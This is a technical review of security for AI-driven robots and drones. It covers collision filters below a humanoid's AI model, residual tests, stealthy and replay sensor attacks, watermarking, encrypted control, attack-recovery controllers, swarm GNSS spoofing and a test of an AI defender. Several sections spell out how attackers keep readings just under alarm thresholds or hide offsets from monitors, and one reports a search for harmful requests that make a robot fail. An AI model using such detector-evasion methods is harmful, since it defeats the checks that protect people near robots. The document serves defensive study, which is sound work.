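Bao and colleagues found failures in all seven filters they simulated. They reproduced one failure for each filter on a real Unitree G1, using only its upper body and a stationary obstacle. Because they chose failures that had already occurred in simulation, the tests show that these failures can happen on a physical robot, but not how common they are.

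The researchers also measured how easily an attacker could find a harmful request in simulated scenarios they already knew to be vulnerable. Their search tool succeeded in 3,277 of 5,000 trials, compared with 1,760 for random guessing. That is 1.86 times as many, not the three times stated in the paper's summary. The random result is more worrying because about a third of arbitrary extra requests made the robot fail in these scenarios, so a robot could fail this way without any attacker.

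Humanoid robots on sale do not yet include the filters in their standard settings, so manufacturers have time to improve them. In the meantime, an operator can forbid new requests from interrupting a scheduled task, though this makes the robot less flexible. A better filter would look several steps ahead, but guaranteeing that a safe command will always exist remains an open problem.

A filter below the AI model is still worth having. A trigger word or a sign cannot change its rules, because the filter works only with positions, speeds and motor limits. If the sensor readings are right and a safe command exists, the filter can guarantee that the next command satisfies its rule, whatever the AI model outputs. Simple limits, such as a speed cap, need even less information because they do not depend on recognising obstacles. Halving the speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter.

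Such a filter would not stop a robot from pouring detergent into a coffee maker, because the movement itself is harmless. It also gives no protection if an intruder can switch it off, as Laflamme said was possible with the G1's collision detection. A manufacturer can make switching it off harder by running the filter on a separate controller that the AI model's computer cannot reprogram.

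## Mathematical results on detection, encryption and control

Like the guarantees behind humanoid collision filters, mathematical results on attack detection hold only under certain conditions. For a robot that fits the equations, a proof can establish things that no number of experiments could, such as that a certain kind of alarm will never catch a certain attack. It can also establish how much a defence reduces the robot's performance. How much these results help with a real robot depends on how well the equations describe it.

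### The residual test

Most of these results concern one simple type of alarm. The robot's software predicts a sensor's reading, subtracts the prediction from the actual reading to get the residual, and raises an alarm if the residual is too large.

The simplest case follows a single quantity, such as a drone's position along a street, through time steps numbered *k*. Salimi, Dey and Ahlén (2018), in *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking*, describe such a system with two equations:

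*x*ₖ₊₁ = *Ax*ₖ + *Bu*ₖ + *w*ₖ

*y*ₖ = *Cx*ₖ + *v*ₖ

| Symbol | Meaning | For a hovering drone |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | State | Distance from the hover point |
| *u* | Command | Movement the controller asks for |
| *w* | Random disturbance, with variance *Q* | Gusts of wind |
| *y* | Sensor reading | Position from the GNSS receiver |
| *v* | Random sensor noise, with variance *R* | Receiver error |
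| *A* | How much of the state carries over to the next step | 1, since a drone left alone stays where it is |
| *B*, *C* | Effect of a command on the state, and of the state on the reading | 1 and 1 |

The estimator is a Kalman filter, the standard method for systems of this kind. It starts each step with a prediction *p*ₖ of the state, which gives the residual *r*ₖ = *y*ₖ − *Cp*ₖ. It then corrects the prediction by *K* times the residual and predicts the next state:

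*p*ₖ₊₁ = *A*(*p*ₖ + *Kr*ₖ) + *Bu*ₖ

The gain *K* determines how much weight the filter gives a new reading relative to its prediction. It equals *CP*/(*C*²*P* + *R*), where *P* is the variance of the prediction error. The controller multiplies the corrected estimate by a fixed number *L* to get the command *u*ₖ. Without an attack, the residual follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance *C*²*P* + *R*.

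A robot with several sensors usually combines its residuals into a chi-squared score, the sum of their squares, scaled by their normal spread. According to *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017), the alarm threshold for this score depends only on the number of sensors and the false alarm rate the designer will accept.

### Attacks that leave no trace

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) showed in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* that an attack on a linear system without noise is completely undetectable if and only if it produces exactly the readings that an unattacked system would produce from some other starting state. In the single-quantity system with *C* = 1, the attacker does this by adding to the readings an offset *d* that changes as the system itself would, so that *d*ₖ₊₁ = *Ad*ₖ.

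The harm this allows depends on *A*, because the hidden offset must fade if *A* is below 1 but can stay constant forever if *A* is exactly 1, as it is for the hovering drone. If a drone's position readings were all 5 metres too far east from the moment it was switched on, it would fly 5 metres too far west and its residuals would be normal.

If *A* is above 1, the system is unstable without control, and the hidden offset grows. In a balancing humanoid, for example, an uncorrected tilt error might grow by 3% every 10 milliseconds. An attacker could start with an offset of a hundredth of the residual's standard deviation, too small to distinguish from noise. The residual would soon return to normal as the filter adapted, but the offset would be a thousand times larger after about 2.3 seconds. The robot would fall over while the controller held the false tilt at zero.

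The same problem can arise in systems with many sensors. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) shows that an attacker who knows the robot, its controller and its detector, and can alter the right sensors, can make the estimation error grow without limit while the residual stays within its permitted range.

Pasqualetti and colleagues also found that a monitor that only checks whether simultaneous readings agree will miss any attack on the system's motion, whereas one that follows the readings over time is much harder to evade. They assume an attacker who knows the model and the full state at every moment, so few real attackers would do as well. The hidden offset has to appear in every sensor that measures the motion, so a single tilt sensor that the attacker cannot reach would expose the attack on the humanoid. A robot that can fall over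 should therefore have at least one well-protected sensor for balance.

### False alarms and hidden errors

Most attackers cannot match the system's motion exactly, but the alarm has to tolerate ordinary noise, so it also misses attacks of about the same size. *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* (2021) notes that operators often choose the smallest alarm threshold that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms.

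Suppose the software checks the drone's residual 100 times a second, and the residual has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. With the threshold at 1.96 standard deviations (19.6 centimetres), normal noise exceeds it in 5% of checks, or about 5 times a second, which is too often for the alarm to be usable. With the threshold at 4.89 standard deviations (48.9 centimetres), noise exceeds it about once in a million checks.

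An attacker who knows the filter can send readings that keep the residual just below the threshold. If *K* is 0.01, each check moves the estimated position by a hundredth of the residual, so the 100 checks in one second move it by the full residual. The controller cancels this apparent movement by flying the drone the other way.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | False alarms | Largest residual without an alarm | Position error after one minute |
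|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | About 5 a second | 19.6 cm | 11.8 m |
| 4.89 | About one in 2.8 hours | 48.9 cm | 29.3 m |

Another advantage of the stricter threshold is that if an alarm that normally sounds five times a second stops, its silence is a sign that something is wrong. *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* (2021) therefore considers an attacker who triggers alarms at the usual rate. Such an attack can do more damage, because a test that records only whether an alarm occurred ignores how large the residual was. According to *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017), these attacks can push the state arbitrarily far unless the designer adds other checks.

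A cumulative test (CUSUM) restricts the attacker more. It adds up the sizes of successive residuals, subtracts a fixed allowance at each step, never lets the total fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The attacker can bring the total up to the limit once, but must then keep the average residual size within the allowance to avoid an alarm. With an allowance of one standard deviation, the drone would drift about 6 metres a minute instead of 29.

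*Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a check on whether the residuals vary as randomly as noise should. An attacker then has to mix in residuals of the opposite sign, which slows the drift further. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) suggests changing the threshold at random each period, so that the attacker doesn't know how large a residual will go undetected. All these checks need only a few calculations per reading, and their main drawback is false alarms. The manufacturer writes the test into the control software, but the operator has to deal with the alarms and so should have some say in the threshold.

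### Watermarks against replayed data

An attacker can avoid detection without knowing anything about the filter. In a replay attack, the attacker records normal sensor readings and later plays them back while sending the robot harmful commands. The estimator adapts to the old readings, and in many systems the residual returns to normal. *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) shows that in these systems the detectable trace of a replay fades to zero.

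Physical watermarking, which *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (2014) proposed for industrial control systems, can reveal replayed sensor readings. The controller adds a small random signal to its commands, which makes the robot twitch slightly. Replayed readings show the twitches from the time of the recording instead of the current ones.

The twitches also make the robot less precise. Engineers often measure this loss by the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) cost, the long-run average of *Wx*² + *Uu*². The designer chooses the weights: *W* for position errors and *U* for control effort. Salimi and colleagues showed that a watermark with variance *s*² raises this cost by

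*s*² × [*U* + *B*²(*W* + *L*²*U*)/(1 − (*A* + *BL*)²)]

In their numerical example, *A* is 0.7, *U* is 0.4, and *B*, *C*, *Q*, *R* and *W* are all 1. The best *L* is then about −0.52, and the bracketed term is 1.55. The cost without a watermark is 1.38, so a watermark with a variance of 0.1 raises it by 11%.

The gain in detection depends on *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the data look with and without an attack:

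*D* = ½ ln(1/(1 − λ²)) + ½(*g* − 1 − ln *g*)

Here *g* is the variance of the residual under attack divided by its normal variance, and λ is the correlation between the residual and the watermark under attack. The average delay before detection is at most about |ln *p*|/*D* steps, where *p* is the accepted false-alarm rate. This limit is accurate only when false alarms are rare. The table gives results for the example with *p* = 0.01.

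| Watermark variance | Extra control cost | Delay limit, testing residual and watermark together | Delay limit, testing the residual alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 72 steps | 72 steps |
| 0.1 | 11% | 54 steps | 64 steps |
| 0.5 | 56% | 27 steps | 42 steps |
| 1 | 112% | 16 steps | 28 steps |

The control cost rises in proportion to the variance, but each increase saves fewer steps. Comparing the residual with the watermark saves time at no extra control cost, so a designer should do this before making the watermark stronger. The watermark adds to the control cost all the time, even if the robot is never attacked.

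The attacker in this example invents random readings that vary more than real ones, so the test would eventually catch the attack even without a watermark. The test would miss a true replay without a watermark, but a watermark with a variance of 0.5 would raise the variance of the residual by about 44% in a true replay. Goyal, Somarakis and colleagues extended the formula for this increase to a wider class of controllers and designed the controller and the watermark together in *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022).

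For robots with several motors, both the direction and the strength of the watermark matter. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) finds that, for a fixed control cost, the best watermark usually puts all its energy into one combination of the inputs. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (Naha, Teixeira and colleagues, 2020) extends the cumulative test to systems with several inputs and sensors, including those where a command takes more than one step to affect a reading.

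Watermarks catch attackers who replace sensor readings, but not those who add a hidden offset to genuine readings, because the expected twitches are still there. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that monitors that inject test signals are no more powerful against the all-knowing attacker in their model than monitors that only observe. If the readings travel as digital messages, authenticating each message together with its time would expose a replay without making the robot twitch. The watermark is most useful when the attacker has taken over the sensor or stolen its key.

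### A watermark for a nonlinear robot

The equations so far are linear, so doubling a command doubles its effect. A robot arm is nonlinear because the pull of gravity on each joint changes with the joint's angle. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (Chen, Cecilia and colleagues, 2026) extended watermarking to nonlinear systems.

The exact effect of a watermark on the residual is hard to calculate for nonlinear systems, so Chen and colleagues calculate two bounds. The first is a lower bound on how much a difference between the old and new watermarks changes the predicted reading. The second is an upper bound on how much the watermark disturbs the robot. They then adjust the watermark, controller and estimator together to raise the lower bound while keeping the upper bound below a chosen limit.

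The method was tested on a simulated robot arm with one joint. The watermark switched at random between two values every tenth of a second, and the replay attack began after 70 seconds. Without a watermark, the detector missed the attack. The table gives the results of 1,000 simulations for each design.

| Disturbance limit | Design | Replays detected | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
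| 4 | Original | 100% | 1.22 s | 4.37 s |
| 4 | Adjusted together | 100% | 0.66 s | 1.64 s |
| 1 | Original | 69.5% | 13.15 s | 29.87 s |
| 1 | Adjusted together | 99.6% | 6.01 s | 29.66 s |

Joint design helps, especially when the robot can tolerate little disturbance. But an average delay of 6 seconds is long for an arm working beside a person, and the longest delays lasted nearly all of the 30 seconds shown in the simulation. A second watermark, generated by a chaotic system, had a longer average delay at the higher limit (1.92 seconds after adjustment).

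The guarantee also requires a sensor reading that responds instantly to the motor command, as the simulated arm's did. A real position sensor responds only after the arm has begun to move. Chen and colleagues mention adding an artificial direct channel as a workaround, but did not test the method on a physical robot. They also acknowledge that the older, exact formulas can do better when the system is linear and the noise is normally distributed.

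### Control with encrypted data

Some attacks require a good model of the robot, which an eavesdropper can learn from the robot's messages. Ordinary encryption protects messages on the way to a cloud service, but the service has to decrypt them to calculate a command. With homomorphic encryption, the service can do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted command that only the robot can read.

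In *Designing Optimal Key Lengths and Control Laws for Encrypted Control Systems* (2021), Teranishi, Sadamoto and colleagues considered an eavesdropper who collects encrypted readings, breaks the encryption and estimates how the robot moves. Their method chooses the shortest key that would make this attack take longer than the robot's working life, since a longer key would add computation for no benefit. They found that the controller that makes the robot's motion hardest to estimate also makes the robot more stable, and concluded that choosing a controller involves no trade-off between security and performance.

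This conclusion leaves out the delay that encryption causes. In *Co-Design of Cryptographic Parameters and Delay-Aware Feedback Gain for Encrypted Control Systems* (April 2026), Yeongjun Jang derived an upper limit on that delay. The limit is the sum of the time for sending the encrypted numbers, the travel time in each direction, and the time for encrypting, calculating and decrypting. All of these except the travel time increase with the key length and the number of bits in each encrypted value.

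In Jang's example, an object moves in a straight line, and every 25 milliseconds a controller sets its acceleration from its position and speed. The link carries 250 megabits a second, with a travel time of 2 milliseconds each way. Two readings and a command, as ordinary 64-bit numbers, take 192 bits in total. By Jang's formula, the smallest encrypted version takes about 1.3 million bits.

| Length of the secret key | Bits per encrypted value | Upper limit on the delay |
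|---|---|---|
| 4,096 numbers | 109 | 19 ms |
| 8,192 numbers | 218 | 81 ms |
| 16,384 numbers | 438 | 304 ms |

All three choices meet the same 128-bit security target, which means an attacker would need about 2¹²⁸ operations to break the encryption. The longer keys add no security here because the encrypted values also grow. Larger encrypted values leave room for larger or more precise numbers, but they weaken the encryption for a given key length. Only the shortest key is fast enough for the 25-millisecond cycle.

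Even then, the controller has to tolerate a delay of up to 19 milliseconds. During the delay, the motor continues with the previous command, so a controller that makes large corrections may overshoot in alternating directions, by more each time. Jang compared two controllers that are both stable without delay. The fast one would remove 90% of an error in about 2 cycles, and the gentle one in about 10. With a delay of about 14 milliseconds, the fast controller became unstable. The gentle one stayed stable at every delay tested, and a mathematical check guaranteed its stability for all constant delays up to 19 milliseconds.

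Jang's design procedure therefore tries each set of encryption settings that is secure enough, discards those whose delay exceeds one cycle, and looks for a controller that passes the check. In the example, the robot has to respond about six times more slowly. Teranishi and colleagues' preferred controller puts little weight on control effort, so it tends to make strong corrections, which can cause instability when delayed. There is a trade-off after all, at least when the encrypted calculation takes up much of the cycle.

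Encrypted control at this speed is far too slow for the loop that keeps a drone level and barely fast enough for the navigation loop. Mobile network delays like those in the Turkish and Norwegian flights would alone take longer than Jang's whole cycle. The technique is more suitable for slower decisions, such as planning a route. It also assumes an honest but curious server, which follows its instructions while trying to read the data, so it would not stop a hijacked server from returning a harmful command.

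### Assumptions that real robots break

Most of these results rely on an accurate model of the robot. This is realistic for a factory arm that repeats one task, but a delivery drone becomes lighter when it drops its parcel, so the same command then moves it further. A manufacturer could store one model for each case, or use an algorithm by Liu and colleagues that learns the model while it adjusts the watermark. They proved that the algorithm's estimates converge to the true values, but only for stable linear systems that don't change. If an attacker supplied the readings from the beginning, the algorithm would learn from false data.

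Linearity is a reasonable approximation for a drone that hovers or flies slowly, but a poor one for a drone making sharp turns. Walking robots are even harder to approximate this way, because the forces on a leg change abruptly when the foot hits the ground. Chen and colleagues' method requires smooth motion, and they warn that extending it to systems with abrupt changes would probably make the calculations impractical.

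Real robots violate the assumption of fixed noise more often than any other. Goyal and colleagues treat the size of the noise as known and constant, but wind comes in gusts and GNSS errors grow between tall buildings. If the residual's standard deviation rose by half, false alarms would sound about every 9 seconds instead of once in 2.8 hours. An operator would probably respond by raising the threshold, which would let larger attacks go undetected. Software can adjust the threshold to conditions automatically, but then an attacker might slowly add noise to raise it.

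The one-in-a-million figure also assumes that extreme errors are as rare as the normal distribution predicts, and that each error is independent of the last. GNSS errors from building reflections can be very large and last many seconds. Manufacturers should therefore set thresholds from recorded flights and test them on real drones. Jang's assumption of a constant delay also fails on a mobile network, where some messages arrive much later than others.

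Real conditions differ from the theory in some ways that help the defender. Few attackers know a robot's model, filter gain and threshold, and a real robot can check more than the residual of a single sensor. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) distinguishes between attacks that are hidden from the estimator and attacks that are hidden in the drone's path. A drone that has drifted 29 metres may have normal residuals, but a person watching from the ground, or a camera that recognises the street below, could still detect that it is in the wrong place.

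## Trials of systems that detect attacks and recover from them

A drone that detects a false sensor reading must keep flying without that sensor. Several research groups and one company have built systems for this situation and tested them, mostly in simulators and occasionally on real machines.

### From the alarm to a safe state

Suppose someone spoofs the GNSS receiver of a delivery drone. A typical recovery system goes through four steps:

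1. It notices the false position, usually through a residual test.
2. It compares the sensors with each other to find the bad one. If the camera and the IMU agree with each other but not with the GNSS receiver, it stops using GNSS.
3. It replaces the missing readings with predictions from a model of the drone.
4. It steers the drone to a safe state or finishes the mission, and returns to normal control when the attack ends.

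For the third step, *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) stores the drone's recent states while no alarm sounds. After an alarm, the model predicts the drone's movement from these states, but its predictions get worse quickly. If the model's acceleration is off by a constant *a*, the position error after *t* seconds is ½*at*², so an error of 0.05 metres per second squared puts the position off by 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 22.5 metres after 30. In a slow attack, the states stored just before the alarm may already be false.

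The safe state in the fourth step depends on the machine. A robot mower can stop its blades and wheels and wait for its owner, which usually means only that the lawn is left unfinished. A drone can't safely cut its motors in flight, and it can't hover in one place without trustworthy position data. Even a controlled landing may put it on a road, in a crowd or in the attacker's hands. If the attacker's goal is to make the drone land, an automatic landing achieves it. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the RQ-170, a US surveillance drone that Iran claims to have forced down with a cyber-attack.

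### A learned detector

Sharp manoeuvres and irregular noise make residual tests with fixed thresholds unreliable. In *QUADFormer*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a neural network to recognise GNSS attacks from the pattern of residuals over time. When the network raises an alarm, the drone navigates by its camera and IMU alone until the alarm stops, then starts using GNSS again.

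Across eight combinations of drone model, noise and attack, the network detected 93 to 97% of the time steps under attack, and 89 to 92% of the steps it flagged were really under attack. The cumulative test (CUSUM) detected 58 to 76% of the attacked steps, and 69 to 75% of the steps it flagged were really under attack. CUSUM also kept raising alarms after an attack had ended, because the drone's position estimate had shifted to match the false signal and the true readings then looked wrong.

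About 12% of the time steps in the data were under attack, which implies that the network wrongly flagged between 1.1 and 1.6% of the clean ones. These false alarms do little harm on a drone with a good camera, which only has to do without GNSS for a moment. On a drone without one, they would leave only the IMU.

The network takes about a second to run, and the drone steers by the false position in the meantime. Wang and colleagues consider this delay acceptable, and for GNSS it probably is, since position errors usually build up gradually. The same delay would be far too long for an attack on the gyroscope, because the loop that keeps a drone level runs hundreds of times a second.

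Unlike most researchers in this field, Wang and colleagues also broadcast false GPS signals at a real drone outdoors. They flew two routes, with and without the detector. The paper includes the flight paths but no separate detection rate for these flights, so the tests show that the system can work outdoors but not how often it does.

### Recovery that keeps to the mission's rules

Many older recovery systems aim mainly to prevent a crash. In one *SpecGuard* experiment, a drone was required to stay above 25 metres, but an attack on its gyroscope sent it into a dive. An older system prevented a crash but then flew the drone at 15 metres, where it might have hit a building or a tree.

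SpecGuard is a controller that takes over after an alarm and is designed to keep the drone within the limits already set in the autopilot, such as a minimum height, a distance from obstacles and a boundary the drone must not cross. Dash and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. The score drops gradually as the drone gets closer to breaking a limit, so the controller learns to turn away early. When trained with a pass-or-fail score instead, it broke limits about 25% of the time even without an attack, whereas with the gradual score it broke none in 500 simulated missions.

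In a second round of training, SpecGuard faced an attacking program that was rewarded whenever SpecGuard failed. Dash and colleagues then compared SpecGuard with five older systems in simulation, flying 1,200 missions per system for each type of attack. The table includes the two older systems that did best against sudden attacks.

| System | Rules broken, sudden attacks | Missions completed, sudden attacks | Rules broken, slow attacks | Missions completed, slow attacks |
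|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard | 13.5% | 92.1% | 14.8% | 90.4% |
| DeLorean | About 67% | About 46% | 69.5% | 43% |
| UnRocker | About 67% | About 46% | 86% | 17% |

"Rules broken" is the share of intended violations that happened. A mission counted as completed if it ended within 5 metres of its last waypoint without a crash or a stall. SpecGuard had no collisions, even when it failed, while at least 81% of each older system's failed recoveries ended in one. For most sensors, an attack made the mission 3 to 7% longer.

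Comparing the systems by rule violations favours SpecGuard, because the older systems were never designed to follow those rules. UnRocker, from Jeong and colleagues' *Un-Rocking Drones*, was also built specifically to counter sound attacks. Completed missions and collisions are fairer measures, and they still show a large advantage for SpecGuard.

Much of this advantage comes from the controller used during recovery. When Dash and colleagues kept the predicted readings but returned control to the ordinary autopilot, only 45.8% of missions succeeded, because the autopilot overcorrected. Besides a replacement for the bad sensor, the drone therefore needs a controller that can cope with errors in the predicted readings.

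SpecGuard relies on a detector from the group's earlier work, and the study does not measure that detector's false alarms, missed attacks or delay. A false alarm would probably do little harm, since the researchers deliberately triggered alarms in the 500 attack-free missions. A missed attack is more serious because SpecGuard would not switch on. SpecGuard also does worse when two sensors fail together. Simultaneous attacks on GPS and the gyroscope caused violations in 24% of cases.

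The group also installed SpecGuard on a real drone and a real ground rover and ran 20 missions on each. The drone completed 18 and the rover all 20, and neither crashed. SpecGuard added about 15% to the drone's processor time and 14% to the rover's, roughly twice what DeLorean added. Twenty missions are too few to establish safety, since a drone that crashed in 14% of such missions would have about a 5% chance of flying 20 without a crash.

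The manufacturer would have to build SpecGuard into the autopilot, but the operator would still have to set sensible limits. If the operator's boundary includes part of a motorway, a drone using SpecGuard could follow every rule and still fly over traffic.

### A controller that needs no alarm

Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) removed the separate detector in *ARMOR*. They first trained a "teacher" network in a simulator, which gave it data on which sensor was under attack, by how much and for how long. The teacher learned to condense this information into a short description of the drone's state, and a controller learned to fly from that description. A "student" network then learned to produce nearly the same description from the last 200 sensor readings alone. A real drone would carry only the student and the controller.

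Across attacks on five kinds of sensor, ARMOR completed an average of 88% of simulated missions without a crash. RARL, which was trained directly against an attacking program, completed 83% without a crash. The gap was wider for slow GPS attacks, where ARMOR completed 80.7% of missions and never crashed, while RARL completed 63.2% and crashed in 18.4%.

ARMOR's main advantage is that it better handles attacks it hasn't seen in training. After training only on GPS attacks, it completed 60% of missions under gyroscope attacks and did not crash. RARL completed none and crashed in 60%. This matters because a manufacturer can't train a drone on every future attack. But ARMOR still needs a backup, since it failed to complete 40% of the missions under gyroscope attacks.

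Under GPS attack, 13% of missions using ARMOR failed without a crash, and the paper does not explain why. These failures are puzzling because drones using ARMOR drifted only about 10 centimetres on average, and a mission counted as a success if the drone finished within 5 metres of its goal. All the tests used one model of drone in one simulator, and the paper gives no figure for the computing load on a real drone.

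Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues propose using AI to choose where a drone should land when it is recovering from an attack. Existing recovery controllers need a list of safe places before take-off, but a roof that was empty in the morning may be crowded by noon. In their design, a language model that can interpret images picks a landing place from the drone's camera feed, and a conventional controller flies the drone there. The researchers report that their conventional controller returned a drone to a safe height faster than two older methods. They have not yet tested the complete design, and they acknowledge that the language model might choose an unsafe or unreachable place. They plan to add a verifier to catch such mistakes.

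### When a whole swarm moves together

Drones that fly in formation can check each other's GNSS positions. Each drone measures its distance to the others by short-range radio and compares it with the distance between their reported positions. If one transmitter spoofs them all, they all report nearly the same position, so the two distances immediately stop matching.

A more elaborate attack, GNSS-WASP, uses a separate transmitter for each satellite and shifts all the reported positions by almost the same amount. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, explain why comparisons between drones then do not reveal the attack. If the true positions are *x*₁ and *x*₂ and the attacker adds *b* to both, the reported difference is (*x*₁ + *b*) − (*x*₂ + *b*) = *x*₁ − *x*₂, so the offset cancels, however large it is. In their simulations, one published check flagged 1 of 60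 such attacks, which is below its expected false-alarm rate.

A drone's own motion sensors can still reveal the attack. A monitor that compared GNSS data with readings from these sensors detected all 20 simulated attacks at each speed from 2 to 20 centimetres per second, with one false alarm in ten normal flights. However, it could not determine the drones' true positions.

Park and Yoo gave some drones an independent reference, such as a camera that recognises landmarks at known places, to restore the drones' positions. The distances between the drones determine the shape of the formation, and the drones with a reference determine where that shape belongs on the map. At least three drones must have a reference and not be in a straight line, because otherwise the software cannot distinguish the formation from its mirror image.

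In a simulation of eight drones, the attack moved the swarm about 10 metres off course, and the autopilots' built-in alarms did not go off. Four drones had a reference, and the method located the other four to within about 0.39 metres. In a longer simulation with a slower attack, the error was 0.56 metres. Three references are not enough for a large swarm; with 128 drones, the error for the farthest drones reached 37 metres.

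The reference must also be steady. If it drifts by *γ* centimetres per second, the alarm has to tolerate that drift in normal flight, and the same drift can hide part of an attack in the same direction. An attack must then move the swarm at about 2*γ* before it can be detected. In the simulations, which lasted 80 seconds with the attack starting after 20, this threshold rose to about 2.7*γ*, plus 1.3 centimetres per second for noise. With a drift of 1 centimetre per second, an attack just under 4 centimetres per second could move the swarm by about 2.4 metres undetected.

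The method fails if an attacker corrupts half of the references. The error rose from 0.31 metres with a quarter of them corrupted to 2.27 metres with half. Computing time is a smaller problem. Recovery took 0.15 milliseconds for eight drones but 139 milliseconds for 64, which is too slow for ten updates a second.

Three months later, Park and Yoo (2026), in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, found a trace of the attack that can be detected without landmarks. A satellite is about 20,000 kilometres away, so its signal is almost a flat wave when it crosses a formation. A transmitter 5 kilometres away produces a curved wave, which the attacker can delay but cannot flatten. The curved wave reaches a drone *q* metres from the centre of the formation later than a flat wave would, because it travels an extra *q*²/2*d* metres, where *d* is the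 distance to the transmitter in metres. At the edge of a swarm 90 metres wide, the extra distance is about 20 centimetres.

In simulation, 16 drones detected the attack in 13 to 60% of 10-second periods of straight flight. When they turned in formation and had receivers that measured speed very precisely, they detected it in every period. A swarm that suspects an attack could therefore turn to check, which would require a short detour. An attacker can avoid detection by moving the transmitters farther away.

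### An AI defender on a humanoid and a mower

The earlier trials all concern false sensor readings. In July 2026, Alias Robotics published a test of its Robot Immune System against intruders who break into a robot's software. The firm sells this defence and also developed the AI agent that played the attacker. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a paper that mainly criticises EU law, reports the results.

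The product combines a firewall, tighter settings and activity logs with an AI agent that watches for intrusions and blocks them. The robots were a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Hookii mower.

| | Unitree G1 | Hookii mower |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's objectives achieved without the defence | 79% | 75% |
| Attacker's objectives achieved with the defence | 14% | 8% |
| Time to flag the intrusion | Under 8 seconds | Under 12 seconds |
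| Result for the robot | Kept working | Stopped safely |

With the defence on, the attacker never gained full control of the humanoid or overrode the mower's safety functions. Inspecting the traffic added less than 0.1 milliseconds of delay, which would fit into most control loops.

These results are promising but hard to judge, because the paper does not give the number of attacks, the full list of objectives, the false alarm rate or the processor load. It calls the timeline of the defender's actions "illustrative", so the figures of 8 and 12 seconds are weak evidence of typical performance. It also attributes 38 flaws to the mower, although the March study counted 38 across three products.

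The test also does not show how much the AI agent contributed. Some of the defender's actions repaired known flaws, such as closing the mower's open maintenance service and replacing the humanoid's shared encryption keys. A robot with these repairs and an ordinary firewall might have done nearly as well.

In an independent test, a team with no stake in the result would buy the robots itself and publish the attackers' objectives in advance. It should compare three versions of each robot: one as sold, one with the obvious repairs and a firewall, and one with the full product. The attackers should include people who know how the defender works and who try to deceive or disable it, since Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that an AI defender can itself be attacked. The robots should also do normal work for several weeks, so the team can measure how often the defender blocks their owners.

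### What the attackers knew

| Trial | Setting | How the attack arrived | Attacker's knowledge of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUADFormer | Simulator and outdoor flights | Software, and real radio signals | Attacks not adapted to the detector |
| SpecGuard | Simulator, real drone and real rover | Software that changed the readings | Assumed to know the robot's hardware and software; tests used error patterns from earlier work |
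| ARMOR | Simulator | Software that changed the readings | Attacks not adapted to the controller |
| Swarm recovery | Simulator | Software that changed the positions | Adapted in some tests |
| Swarm detection by curved waves | Simulator | Simulated signals | Adapted in one test |
| Robot Immune System | Two commercial robots | AI agent attacking the software | Not reported |

SpecGuard's real missions roughly matched its simulations, with violations in 10% of cases for the drone and 5% for the rover. This is good evidence that the controller works outside a simulator, but weaker evidence of how it handles real spoofing, because the researchers altered the readings inside the robot in both settings. A real spoofing signal can also make a receiver lose its lock or jump between true and false positions, which may be easier to detect or harder to recover from.

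An attacker who knows the defence can greatly delay detection. When Park and Yoo simulated an attack that started gently and sped up later, their detector took 33.4 seconds to raise the alarm instead of 5.9. The curved-wave method was harder to evade. An attacker who adjusted the transmitters to avoid detection, without moving them farther away, reduced the trace by at most 1.8%.

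## Measured costs in latency, energy and functionality

Most of the robots in the case reports accepted commands without properly checking who sent them. Checking the sender takes time and computing power for every message, and researchers have measured how much for several common designs. They have measured energy use less often, and hardly any data exist on how much useful work a robot loses when its manufacturer locks it down.

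### What protection adds to each message

To authenticate a message, the sender uses a secret key to calculate a short tag from the contents and attaches it. The receiver, which has the same key, repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. Encryption scrambles the contents so that nobody without the key can read them. Both ends need processor time for these steps, and the link has to carry the extra bytes.

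The extra bytes that security adds matter most on slow radios. Many drones use MAVLink, the message format of the autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot. According to *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026), the first version of MAVLink has no authentication, and the second offers optional signing, which authenticates messages but does not encrypt them. The radios that usually carry MAVLink run at 19.2 to 250 kilobits a second.

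*Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro, 2025) describes a system that adds an 8-byte timestamp and a 16-byte tag to each MAVLink message. Those 24 bytes would take 10 milliseconds to send over the slowest of these radios and less than 0.8 milliseconds over the fastest.

The receiver guards against replayed commands by discarding any message whose timestamp falls outside a 400-millisecond window. It also discards a genuine command if the link delays it too long or the two clocks drift apart.

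Starting a connection takes longer than sending a message because the two sides have to prove their identities and agree on a key. Rebolo and colleagues cite an earlier design in which this took a drone and its ground station about 213 milliseconds. When one ground station hands control to another, the drone should therefore authenticate the new station while the old one still has control.

### Benchmarks of ROS 2 and DDS Security

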